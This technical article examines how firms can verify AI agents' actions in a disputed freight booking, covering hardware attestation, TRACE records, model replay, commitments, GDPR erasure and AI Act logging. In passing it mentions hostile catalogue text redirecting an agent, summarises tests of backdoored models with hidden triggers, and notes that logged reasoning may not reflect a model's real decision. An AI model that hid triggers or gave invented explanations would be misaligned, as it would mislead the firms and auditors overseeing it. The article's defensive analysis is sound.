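Most attestation also happens when a program starts. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public-review draft from a US research organisation, separates evidence about the platform, the application's stored image and its running state. According to MITRE's announcement, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch is well established but continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". An intruder could replace a component after one measurement and restore it before the next. Hostile text in a catalogue can also redirect an agent without changing any of its software.

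### Trusting the host and the chip maker

Supplier controls the host, the machine around the TEE, and all traffic to the protected agent passes through it. The host cannot sign an attestation report with the chip's key, but it can withhold a report or delay Buyer's correction until the truck has left. It can also send the agent a false order for 4,000 units, unless the software inside the TEE checks Buyer's signature. If the host's ordinary software writes the report without any hardware key, the report is no stronger evidence than any other statement by Supplier.

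Hardware attestation also requires trusting whoever designed and made the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. The post is about agreements between states to restrict AI development, where a government might pressure a chip maker or tamper with a shipment. A chip maker has little reason to help Supplier win a dispute over 3,600 spare parts, so Buyer can reasonably accept a risk that a government could not.

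Ordinary flaws matter more for Buyer. They fall into a few broad classes:

- Side channels: protected and unprotected programs share parts of the processor, and measurements of timing or memory use can leak secrets between them.
- Faults in the design or firmware: an error in the chip's own code can break the isolation.
- Physical attacks: someone with the machine on a bench can probe or disturb it.
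- Supply-chain attacks: someone alters the hardware or firmware before Supplier receives it.

The security firm Distrust cites Foreshadow, an attack in which a malicious operating system could extract secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves through a processor cache. An attacker who obtains an attestation key can sign reports for software that never ran. A verifier examining an old record therefore has to check which flaws affected the chip and whether Supplier had installed the fixes. An outside log can show that the report existed before researchers published a flaw, but it can't rule out that someone was already using the flaw.

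### What TRACE records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to create a common format for such evidence for agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells software for protected computing, contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the contribution on 25 August and listed AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers. The chip makers know the hardware well, but they have a commercial interest in evidence that requires their chips.

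PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for the developer preview, gives an example of a record for a payments agent. The record is a single signed object with these main parts:

| Part | What it holds in the example | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The format, the issue time and a public key | RATS (the architecture in RFC 9334) and EAT, a format for attestation claims |
| Subject | The agent's identifier | SPIFFE, which gives identities to programs |
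| Model | Provider, model name, version and a hash of the weights | AIBOM, an inventory of a model's components |
| Runtime | The type of chip, the measurement and a link to AMD's server | None listed |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the software enforced them | None listed |
| Data class | The label "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and a count of three | MCP and A2A |
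| Build | Where the software came from and its hash | SLSA, for the origin of software |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the appraisal service and its policy | EAR, a format for appraisal results |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public registry | SCITT |

Someone with the record can check it without contacting the firm that issued it. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 hardware, as well as OPAQUE's own platform by arrangement.

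TRACE is useful in a dispute because one record ties a policy and a set of tool calls to a measured environment. If Supplier later substitutes a more lenient policy, its hash will not match the one in the record. But the record contains only a hash of the tool calls, so Supplier still has to keep the transcript and disclose it. The data label is accurate only if somebody classified the data correctly. A recorded count of three tool calls includes only those that reached the recording software.

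The model field in the example names one of Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights Anthropic does not give to customers. If Supplier called such a model over the internet, the chip in Supplier's machine could measure the program that made the call, but not the weights on Anthropic's servers. The hash of the weights would have to come from Anthropic, preferably with an attestation from its own hardware. Supplier could attest the weights itself if it ran an open-weight model inside the TEE.

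The example's numerical issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, while its registry address gives 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip in a made-up record, but a signature would not expose it. A verifier would have to compare the two dates.

*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) explains that a TRACE record can show that a workload ran under stated conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. TRACE also does not protect a TEE against side channels or record the model's internal chain of thought. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore goes too far when he says, in a quote published by Infosecurity Magazine, that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did."

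Adoption is hard to judge. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated build systems can download a package many times, so few firms may be using it. It is also unclear who is responsible for the technical work. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

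### Running the model again

Most firms reach their language model through a provider's servers, where they usually cannot get hardware attestation. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes replay as a substitute. In the second version of the paper, from 19 March 2026, each agent's certificate contains a "reproducibility commitment" at one of three levels: full, statistical or none. After an incident, a verifier reruns the declared model with the recorded input and settings and compares the outputs, which must be identical under a full commitment and similar enough to pass a threshold under a statistical one.

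The verifier also has to know that the input is genuine. Zhou requires the sender and the recipient to sign a hash of it, so Supplier could not invent an order for 4,000 units to explain its agent's booking unless the sender colluded.

Zhou tested how reproducible the outputs of nine models from seven providers were with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The plan was to run 100 prompts, covering six types of task, ten times on each model. That would take 9,000 calls, but the paper reports 5,400, which would match 60 prompts. Zhou made 15,120 pairwise comparisons of outputs, using four measures of similarity.

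| Measure | Same model | Models from different providers | Combined error at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching characters, position by position | 0.538 | 0.114 | 43 points |
| Shared words | 0.710 | 0.321 | 41 points |
| Weighted word frequency | 0.839 | 0.586 | 53 points |
| Short runs of characters | 0.871 | 0.640 | 46 points |

The last column follows from Youden's J, a statistic in the paper that equals one minus the sum of the share of genuine replays that fail and the share of substitutes that pass. The models are clearly different on average, but a single comparison often gives the wrong answer. Zhou assumes elsewhere that a substitute passes the character test only about 2% of the time. The table implies that a threshold strict enough to achieve this would reject at least 41% of genuine replays across the nine models.

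Scores also varied widely around the average. On matching characters, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. This is partly due to the measure, since one extra word near the start shifts every later character out of position. Zhou recommends separate thresholds for each task and model, and flags an output if any of the four measures fails. Flagging on any single failure should catch more substitutes, but it will also produce more false alarms.

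The difference between models was smallest for JSON, which matters for orders because many agents write tool calls in that format. Same-model JSON outputs were only 2.6 times as similar as outputs from different models. This is expected, because two competent models given the same order should produce nearly the same JSON. Zhou also mainly compares models from different providers, so the results give less evidence about a provider that substitutes a smaller model of its own without saying so.

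In a separate test, Zhou altered three small open-weight models so that certain inputs triggered hidden behaviour. Replay detected at least 90% of the substitutions in each of 357 configurations, and about 99% on average. Zhou accepts that more careful attackers might produce a model that stays closer to the original.

Repeated checks can limit how often a substitute differs. If a model passes *n* independent checks on typical prompts, then at confidence 1 − α the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most

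ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 99% confidence, ε is about 9% after 50 passes and about 2.3% after 200. But a dispute usually concerns one order, and a model that adds a zero to one order in 1,000 would pass 200 checks about 82% of the time (0.999^200). The verifier can replay the disputed order if the provider still offers the same model version.

Replay also tests consistency, not correctness. A model that misreads the catalogue in the same way every time will pass perfectly.

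### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Zhou claims that an agent with no reproducibility commitment limits what a verifier can establish about every agent after it. Suppose Buyer's agent passes work to Supplier's agent, which sends a booking to Carrier's agent, and only Supplier's agent has no commitment. A replay can show that Carrier's agent handled the booking properly, but not that Supplier's declared model wrote it, so Carrier's agent may have processed the wrong input correctly. The same uncertainty applies to any later agent that relies on Carrier's output. A missing record has a similar effect, because the verifier then has no authenticated input to replay.

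The argument is valid for the claim that every output came from the declared models, all the way back to the person who gave the instruction. It follows almost directly from the definitions. But verification need not stop at Supplier, because Carrier's conduct and the signatures on both sides can still be checked. Comparing the signed order with the signed booking shows where the figure changed, though not which model changed it. The firms could also check the result automatically by requiring the booking to match the order.

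Zhou's formula for the depth of verification returns the position of the first agent without a commitment, or the length of the chain if every agent has one. It therefore gives the same score to a fully verifiable chain and to one in which only the last agent lacks a commitment. The formula also doesn't account for errors that add up across agents. If three agents could each differ from their declared models in up to 9% of cases, up to 27% of chains could contain a difference.

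Zhou recommends placing highly reproducible models in the middle of a chain and less reproducible ones at the ends. If an unverifiable agent must be in the middle, the firms should add a checkpoint after it, such as human review, a TEE or a second run. The placement rule could lead a firm to choose a model for repeatability when another might make fewer mistakes, since the three models that Zhou marks as reasoning models all scored below 0.41 on matching characters. A checkpoint on the quantity looks more useful, although a person who approves "400 units" confirms the figure but not which model wrote it.

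### When a proof of the computation is practical

A cryptographic proof can show that a program produced a given output from a given input, without the verifier running the program again. Producing such proofs for language models still takes a great deal of computation. Zhou cites about 120 seconds per proof for BAID, a system that proves a full run of a model with 7 billion parameters, but did not rerun BAID. At that rate, proving 59 model calls one after another, one for each action in the typical session described earlier, would take nearly two hours. That delay might be acceptable for a large financial settlement, but hardly for a routine order. Proofs for larger models need more computation, and if the weights are secret, only the provider can produce the proof.

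Small, fixed calculations are much better candidates for proof. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub accepts a proof that an agent ran approved code, such as a dosage calculation, if the proof matches the registered hash of the audited code. Supplier could use the same method to prove that a freight price followed the agreed formula. But if Buyer may see all the inputs, it can repeat the calculation itself, so a proof is useful mainly when some inputs are confidential.

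Zhou also tested a smaller proof for replays, which shows only that two outputs are similar enough. Creating it took 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096, and checking it took about 1.3 milliseconds. It does not prove that the declared model produced the second output, so the verifier has to trust whoever ran the replay. The proof also convinces only the verifier it was made for. If Supplier made one for Buyer's auditor, Buyer could not use it to persuade a court.

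### Explanations in the log

Agents often log reasons along with their actions. The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a signed format for agent conversations that includes "reasoning traces", the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Such a record could show that Supplier's model wrote "the catalogue counts in packs of ten, so 400 means 4,000 pieces" before it booked the truck.

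With good evidence about the model, that would establish that the model produced those words, but not that the packs caused the decision. An explanation is another output, and the model could have written a plausible reason for a figure it would have chosen anyway. Signing the text or attesting the software doesn't connect the stated reason to the calculation behind the figure.

A verifier can still use the explanation to guide an investigation. They can check whether the catalogue really counted in packs, and whether the model had received that page before it wrote the booking. If the model had not received the page, the explanation is probably wrong. If it had, the verifier can run the model many times with the page and many times without it. If the figure changes from 4,000 to 400 when the page is missing, the runs are evidence, independent of the model's explanation, that the page influenced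 the booking.

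## Proving records to another firm without revealing their contents

Buyer wants to see the booking Supplier sent to Carrier, record 89 in Supplier's log, to find out where 400 became 4,000. Suppose the record contains the quantity, the freight rate Supplier negotiated, and the name of another customer whose goods share the truck. Supplier has good reasons to keep the rate and the name from Buyer even if it did nothing wrong. It could send Buyer only the record's hash, but the hash may reveal more than Supplier expects, and it proves very little if Supplier never produces the record.

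### Guessing what a hash hides

Reversing a hash function is impractical, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches a shared hash. Suppose Supplier shares the hash of a field that contains only the order quantity, and a competitor knows that orders range from 1 to 10,000 units. The competitor can hash "1", "2", "3" and so on until a result matches. This takes at most 10,000 guesses, or a tenth of a second at Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash.

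Hashing several fields together helps only if outsiders cannot predict them. If the record also contains a unit price between €0.01 and €100.00, there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million combinations, which take about 17 minutes to try at the same speed. Buyer would need fewer guesses, because it already knows the part, the order number and the quantity it ordered.

Supplier can prevent this by adding a random secret before hashing. For a message *m* and a secret *s* of 128 bits, the hash becomes

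c = H(s || m)

The competitor now also has to guess *s*, which has 2^128 possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all for a single quantity would take about 10^19 years. Cryptographers call *c* a commitment. It hides the quantity, and Supplier cannot later claim that *c* stood for a different quantity, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash.

Engineers often call the added value a salt, which can be misleading because password systems usually store the salt next to the hash, so a thief gets both. If Supplier stored the added value with the hash, the quantity would be as easy to guess as before.

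Supplier has to store the secret because it needs the secret to prove what the record contained. Anyone else who gets the secret can test guesses about the contents, so Supplier should give it only to firms that are allowed to see them. Carrier already knows what the booking says, so Supplier can send the secret with the booking. Buyer could then ask Carrier for proof if Supplier refuses to provide it.

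Each record needs its own secret. If Supplier reused a secret, disclosing it for one record would expose the others that share it to guessing. Supplier could derive the secrets from one master key to save storage, but then it could not destroy the secret for one record without destroying the master key.

### Revealing one field and withholding the rest

If Supplier hashes record 89 as a whole, as Sharif's format does, it has to show Buyer the whole record to prove any part of it. Instead, it can hash each field with a separate secret and then combine the results:

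- f_i = H(s_i || canon(name_i, value_i))
- record hash = H(f_1 || f_2 || … || f_n)

| Field in record 89 | What Buyer receives |
|---|---|
| Quantity: 400 | The value and its secret |
| Unit: pieces | The value and its secret |
| Freight rate | Only the field's hash |
| Other customer on the truck | Only the field's hash |

Buyer hashes the first two fields, combines those hashes with the other two and checks that the result leads to a head it trusts. Including each field's name in its hash stops Supplier from passing off a weight of 400 kilograms as a quantity of 400.

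Supplier still chooses what to reveal. If it discloses "400" and withholds "packs of ten", Buyer gets a valid proof of a misleading figure. The firms should therefore agree in advance which fields must be disclosed together, and keep the field names visible even where the values are hidden.

### Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs

When fields are hashed separately, every recipient sees the same record hash, so two recipients can tell they were shown the same document. Some signature schemes avoid this. The issuer signs a list of values, and the holder creates a fresh proof that reveals some of them and shows that the issuer signed the whole list.

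Zhou uses one of these schemes, BBS+, for agents' certificates. In Zhou's basic version, a verifier must see an agent's full list of tools to recompute its hash, so another firm could learn which proprietary tools the agent uses. With BBS+, Supplier's agent could prove that it has permission to book freight without showing the rest of its certificate.

Verification takes 97 microseconds in the basic version and 13.8 milliseconds in the enhanced one, about 140 times as long. The enhanced version also includes a zero-knowledge proof about replayed outputs, so selective disclosure alone may be faster. Both times are short compared with a call to a language model. But Zhou applies BBS+ to certificates, not to log records. Fresh proofs are less useful for log records, because Buyer needs to know that the proof concerns the booking in its own case.

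A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden value meets a condition. Pedersen commitments, which use multiplication instead of a hash function, allow a simple example:

C = g^m · h^r

Here *m* is the quantity, *r* is a random secret, and *g* and *h* are public numbers. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime. Suppose the order and the booking have commitments C_1 and C_2, with the same quantity but different secrets, and Supplier knows both secrets. Supplier reveals only the difference d = r_1 − r_2. An insurer then checks that

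C_1 = C_2 · h^d

The insurer learns that the two quantities match, but not what they are. If the quantities differed, Supplier could not find a suitable *d*, provided it does not know which power of *g* gives *h*. In a toy version with remainders modulo 23, *g* = 2, *h* = 3, a quantity of 4 and secrets of 7 and 5, the commitments are 9 and 1. The difference between the secrets, *d* = 2, passes the check because 1 · 3² = 9.

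More general systems can prove statements about a whole record, such as "the log behind this head contains a booking for the quantity on Buyer's order, at a freight rate below €600". Buyer sees the head, the statement and the proof, while the record stays with Supplier. The proof has to cover every hash between the record and the head, and proving SHA-256 hashes takes a lot of computation, so creating the proof could take far longer than creating the replay proof that Zhou measured, which only compares two texts.

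Even a proof that reveals nothing else reveals the answer to the question asked. If Buyer may repeatedly ask whether the freight rate is below a figure of its choice, ten answers are enough to find any whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024, because each answer halves the range. The firms should therefore agree on the questions in advance. For a single dispute, having an auditor read record 89 in confidence and sign a statement about the quantity may be simpler. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for a check that firms repeat on thousands of orders.

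### Encrypted receipts and what remains visible

Firms can also encrypt a record so that only one named reader can open it. In Figuera's Sello, for example, only the agent's owner can read the receipts in the public log. Sello uses the HPKE standard, which derives a fresh secret from the owner's public key and then encrypts the receipt with a fast cipher. Outsiders cannot see the hashes inside, so they cannot test guesses against them.

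Supplier's signature covers the encrypted receipt, so a court cannot check the signature against the decrypted text alone. Buyer can also release the secret for that one receipt, which its software can recompute. This is safer than handing over its private key, which would expose every receipt encrypted to the same key.

Encryption does not hide the pattern of trade:

| What is visible | Who sees it | What it may reveal |
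|---|---|---|
| The identifier of Supplier's key | Anyone who reads the log | How many receipts Supplier issues |
| The time of each entry | Anyone who reads the log | When Supplier is busy |
| The hash of the agent's token | Anyone who reads the log | Which receipts belong together |
| A search for that hash | The log's operator | Who owns the agent |

Outsiders cannot guess the token from its hash because the token contains a signature, but every firm that receives the token can compute the hash. If Buyer's agent shows the same token to three competing suppliers, each supplier can find the others' receipts in the log and identify those suppliers by their keys. Buyer can prevent this by issuing a separate token for each supplier.

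Cross-links also reveal how many records a firm writes. Buyer received Supplier's head after record 88. If the next receipt, a week later, refers to record 940, Buyer knows that Supplier wrote 852 more records in that week.

The supplier can hide some of this by publishing heads on a fixed schedule or adding dummy records, but each measure has a drawback. Hourly publication leaves up to an hour of records unprotected. A separate log for each customer would hide the total volume, but customers could no longer compare heads to detect conflicting histories.

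### When the original is missing

Hiding a record's contents makes losing the original more serious. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* treats the retained original as necessary for meaningful verification. If Supplier has deleted record 89 and its secret, the hash shows that some record existed by a certain time, but not what quantity it contained. A verifier could have found the quantity, 400, by checking guesses against a plain hash of it, but the added secret prevents the verifier as well as the competitor from doing this.

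Figuera acknowledges that if the owner loses its private key, nobody can read its past receipts. The first version of Sello does not include key escrow, in which a third party holds a spare copy of the key.

Supplier may also claim to have lost a record that would hurt it. The firms therefore have to agree how long each must keep the contents and secrets, who may demand them, and what happens if a firm cannot produce them. For example, the verifier could accept Buyer's account of any record that Supplier had to keep but did not produce. Laws and contracts may set minimum retention periods. Firms should keep the secrets as well as the contents, since a record cannot be matched to its hash without its secret.

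*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also proposes regularly checking that stored originals still match their anchored hashes, and anchoring the results. A weekly check could reveal that record 89 was missing while Carrier still had its copy. The paper reports no test of this arrangement. It also calls for rules on redaction before hashing, because a record redacted after hashing will no longer match its hash.

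### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many cases, to have data about them erased. If record 89 names the truck's driver, the driver could ask Supplier to delete the name. One exception covers data that a firm needs to defend a legal claim, so Supplier may be able to keep the name while the dispute lasts. Afterwards, it needs a way to delete the name without invalidating the rest of the log.

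This is possible if the chain covers commitments instead of the records themselves:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || c_i), with c_i = H(s_i || canon(r_i))

Supplier deletes the record *r_i* and the secret *s_i*, keeps *c_i*, and adds a new record of when and why it deleted them. A verifier can still recompute every head, so it does not have to accept a broken link, as it would with the tombstones in Sharif's format. If Supplier hashed the fields separately, it can delete only the driver's name and that field's secret, and still prove the quantity.

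Alternatively, Supplier can encrypt each record with a separate key and later destroy that key. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, but the encrypted text remains, and someone might break the encryption one day or already have the key.

In either case, Carrier and Buyer may hold copies. Giving Carrier the secret protects Buyer if Supplier withholds the record, but Supplier then cannot complete the erasure alone.

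### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, July 2026) treat a hash of personal data as personal data too, even when the hash is made with an added secret. Once a firm deletes the secret, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", provided that the secret was well chosen and never leaked and that nobody has broken the algorithm. The EDPB considers hashes without a secret generally insufficient on a public blockchain. The guidelines apply only in part to a chain that one firm runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests the same protective measures there.

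The guidelines recommend keyed hashes and commitments where a firm has to put personal data on a blockchain, but a later passage advises against recording hashed personal data there because erasure is often difficult. The two passages are compatible if the second concerns hashes computed without a secret, but the EDPB does not say so explicitly. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, so firms have to assess their own arrangements.

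For the driver's name, the result depends on what survives:

| What survives | Who can link the hash to the driver |
|---|---|
| A plain hash of the name | Anyone with a list of Carrier's drivers, by guessing |
| The hash and its secret | Anyone who has both and such a list |
| The hash at Buyer, and the name and secret at Carrier | Carrier, and anyone to whom Carrier gives them |
| Only the hash, after every firm has deleted the name and secret | Nobody, by any known practical method |

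Lawyers disagree mainly about the third case. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) on pseudonymised data that an EU banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the judgment as allowing the same data to be personal for the sender but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. On that reading, the hash could be anonymous for Buyer while Carrier still has the name. Baker Botts, another law firm, takes the stricter view that data is non-personal only if no actor in the processing chain has reasonably likely means of identification. Buyer's hash would then remain personal data until Carrier deleted the name or the secret.

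The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, also assesses data separately for each firm. But under the draft, the hash is personal data for Buyer too if Buyer is reasonably likely to pass it to a firm that can identify the driver. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition. A company that hosts the log on Supplier's behalf has to assess the data from Supplier's position. In this dispute Buyer would probably send its evidence to Carrier for comparison, so Buyer should treat the hash as personal data.

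Legislation may not resolve the disagreement soon. The European Commission proposed adding a test specific to each firm to the GDPR, but a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, removed it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the removal preserves a core safeguard, because firms can often identify people in pseudonymised data by combining it with other data. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the proposal was still before the Council in June 2026, and the latest compromise text also left out the test.

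## What law, standards and contracts require

Data protection law limits how long Supplier may keep the driver's name, but other laws require firms to keep records. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act require much less than an audit chain, and they probably don't apply to an agent that orders spare parts.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The Act imposes these duties only on systems that it classes as high-risk. Three articles contain most of them:

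- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to keep the logs under its control.

Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for deployers. A commercial dispute can start well after six months, so a firm could lawfully delete a log that its counterparty still needs.

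Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the logs must serve: helping to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting monitoring of the system in operation. Resolving disputes between firms is not among them. Supplier could record enough to serve all three without storing a hash of Buyer's order or sending Buyer a receipt.

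Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that it prescribes no log format and does not use the term "tamper-proof". The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Logs for these systems must include details like the period of use and the database searched.

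The same article's claim that a developer's agent is "probably high-risk" is doubtful for ordinary purchasing. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk areas in the Act's Annex III include recruitment, workforce management, creditworthiness and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, and ordering 400 spare parts falls under neither annex.

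A firm cannot avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk task among several agents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that linked agents count as one system if their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose. If Carrier used one agent to collect delivery times and another to turn them into performance ratings for its drivers, the two together would probably be high-risk, even if a manager approved every rating.

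### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

Some widely available documents still give August 2026 as the start date, including the Help Net Security article, which appeared while the delay was only a proposal, and the March 2026 version of Sharif's draft format for agents' logs. Sharif's draft also wrongly describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to follow recognised standards, when that provision lists the three purposes.

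Legal 500 notes that the new dates do not depend on when the technical standards are ready, so firms should not count on another extension. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules apply to systems for public authorities.

### Unfinished standards

A European standard can make it easier to show compliance with the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write and publish the standard. The European Commission then reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this reference creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that a firm that follows the standard meets the matching legal requirements.

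The European standard on logging is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning that it is not a European Standard. Its table of contents lists clauses on log storage, retention and protection, but each starts on the same page as the next clause, so they are probably too short to contain detailed rules on cryptography.

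The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers general capabilities and requirements for AI logs. Countries voted on an earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. According to Smith, the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

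CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure to speed up AI standards by letting a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. Comments are then addressed in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 skips the vote, firms could get a standard sooner but might have to adapt to a revision soon afterwards. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first AI Act standard to receive an Official Journal reference. Following EN 18286 does not create a presumption that a firm's logs comply with Article 12.

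Formats from individual authors have a much weaker standing. An Internet-Draft expires after six months at most unless its author renews or replaces it. Sharif's first version is labelled "Standards Track", but this is only the author's aim, and the IETF's tracker listed no intended status or publication stream for it. By contrast, the IETF has published the SCITT architecture as an RFC. A vendor that claims to conform to Sharif's format is following a proposal, although two firms can make it binding on each other by specifying the exact version in their contract.

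In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. NIST asked how firms could identify agents, delegate authority to them and keep verifiable logs that connect their actions to a person's approval. The paper invites comments on possible work and places no duties on firms.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, may have more immediate commercial influence. Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs. Kuan's product would benefit from such a requirement, so a firm should check the standard's wording before buying a tool to meet it. Certification would make Supplier's log independent of Supplier only if the standard required someone outside the firm to hold the log's heads.

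### What a regulator might receive

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a package of evidence for outside auditors. In the May 2026 version, enforcement software sits between the agent and the systems it uses. The software checks and logs the agent's actions, and signs a summary when each session closes. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or accounting firm, gets temporary read-only access and produces a package covering an agreed scope.

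| Part of the package | What it could contain in the example |
|---|---|
| Session summaries | When Supplier's agent started and finished, what it asked to do, and how often a person intervened |
| Event log entries | The detailed record of each request and decision |
| Reasons for policies | Why Supplier sends orders above 500 units to a manager |
| Reasons for decisions | Why the manager approved this order |
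| Alerts | A warning that the agent's action did not match its declared plan |
| Violation records | Actions that the software refused under fixed prohibitions |
| Chain of custody | The package's hash and signature, who produced it and when |

The package records the reasons for human approvals, which have no obvious place in Sharif's format. Sato also separates auditing from approval. The people who receive alerts and review sessions cannot belong to the chain that resolves the agent's escalations.

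The alert for mismatched actions would catch only some errors. If Supplier's agent declares that it will book transport for 400 units and then books 4,000, the software raises an alert and stops the session until a person resolves the problem. But if the agent misreads the order as 4,000 units, it declares and books that number, so the software finds no mismatch.

The main weakness for Buyer is that Supplier still controls much of the process. Supplier grants the auditor access and sets the scope, and that scope could leave out the session in which Buyer's correction arrived. Sato forbids the enforcement software from suppressing records, but Supplier runs that software and could modify it. Only the strictest of Sato's three levels requires attested hardware and requires each session summary to be submitted to an outside log before the session closes. At that level, Supplier could not later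 replace a summary without contradicting the outside copy. The package also contains only Supplier's records, so a regulator would need similar packages from Buyer and Carrier to compare them.

Sato requires the operator to replace a stolen signing key and sign all affected records again. The operator should also keep the original signatures and any outside receipts, because a new signature shows only what the operator endorsed after the theft and does little to prove what the record contained before it.

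The draft claims that its records satisfy Article 12(3) and invites firms to cite its table in their compliance documents. The table presents Article 12(3) as a general rule on traceability, but that provision concerns remote biometric identification. The table also links Article 12(2) to retention periods, which are in Article 19. Firms should therefore compare the records with the Act themselves.

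### How an audit chain would fare in court

A court first decides whether it may consider a log (admissibility), then how much to believe it (weight). An audit chain usually matters more for weight, since courts have long admitted electronic records that somebody could have edited.

In the EU, the eIDAS Regulation covers electronic signatures, timestamps and, since its amendment in 2024, electronic ledgers. A court cannot refuse a timestamp or ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. Qualified services come from providers that a national authority has approved and supervises. Courts must presume certain facts about these services unless the other side disproves them.

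| Evidence | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary timestamp or ledger | Nothing specific, so the court decides what it is worth |
| Qualified timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data has not changed since |
| Qualified electronic ledger | The records are in the correct chronological order and have not changed |

Only qualified providers can create and manage a qualified ledger, so Supplier's own audit chain would not be one. Supplier can get much of the same benefit by having a qualified provider timestamp its heads. If one of those heads covers record 88, in which Supplier accepted an order for 400 units, Supplier would find it hard to argue later that the record originally showed 4,000. The presumption does not cover the number of units on the truck, and it does not prevent Supplier from getting valid timestamps for two conflicting histories.

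US federal courts normally require some evidence that a record is what a party claims it is. Since 2017, two rules have allowed a qualified person to provide this in a written certification instead of testifying:

- Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic system that produces accurate results.
- Rule 902(14) covers copies of data that somebody has authenticated by a digital method, such as comparing hashes.

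Suppose an engineer copies Supplier's log, finds that the copy has the same hash as the original, and certifies this under Rule 902(14). The certificate shows only that the copy matches the log as it was when copied. If Supplier had rewritten the log the day before, the certificate alone would not expose the change, but an earlier head held by Buyer would.

The opponent can challenge the certification or object on other grounds, including hearsay, the rule against using out-of-court statements to prove that their contents are true. Buyer can usually use Supplier's own statements against Supplier. To use its own log in its favour, Supplier may need an exception to the hearsay rule, such as the one for routine business records. A judge can refuse that exception if the way Supplier prepared the records makes them untrustworthy. Chain heads that outside parties held before the complaint would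 help Supplier answer that objection.

A court may believe an ordinary log if bank payments, emails or a credible employee support it, and it may give little weight to a valid chain if a weighbridge ticket contradicts it. Help Net Security's article on the AI Act therefore goes too far when it claims that a log has no evidentiary value if someone could have altered it unnoticed. The article's author develops the signing package Asqav.

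### Three levels of shared control

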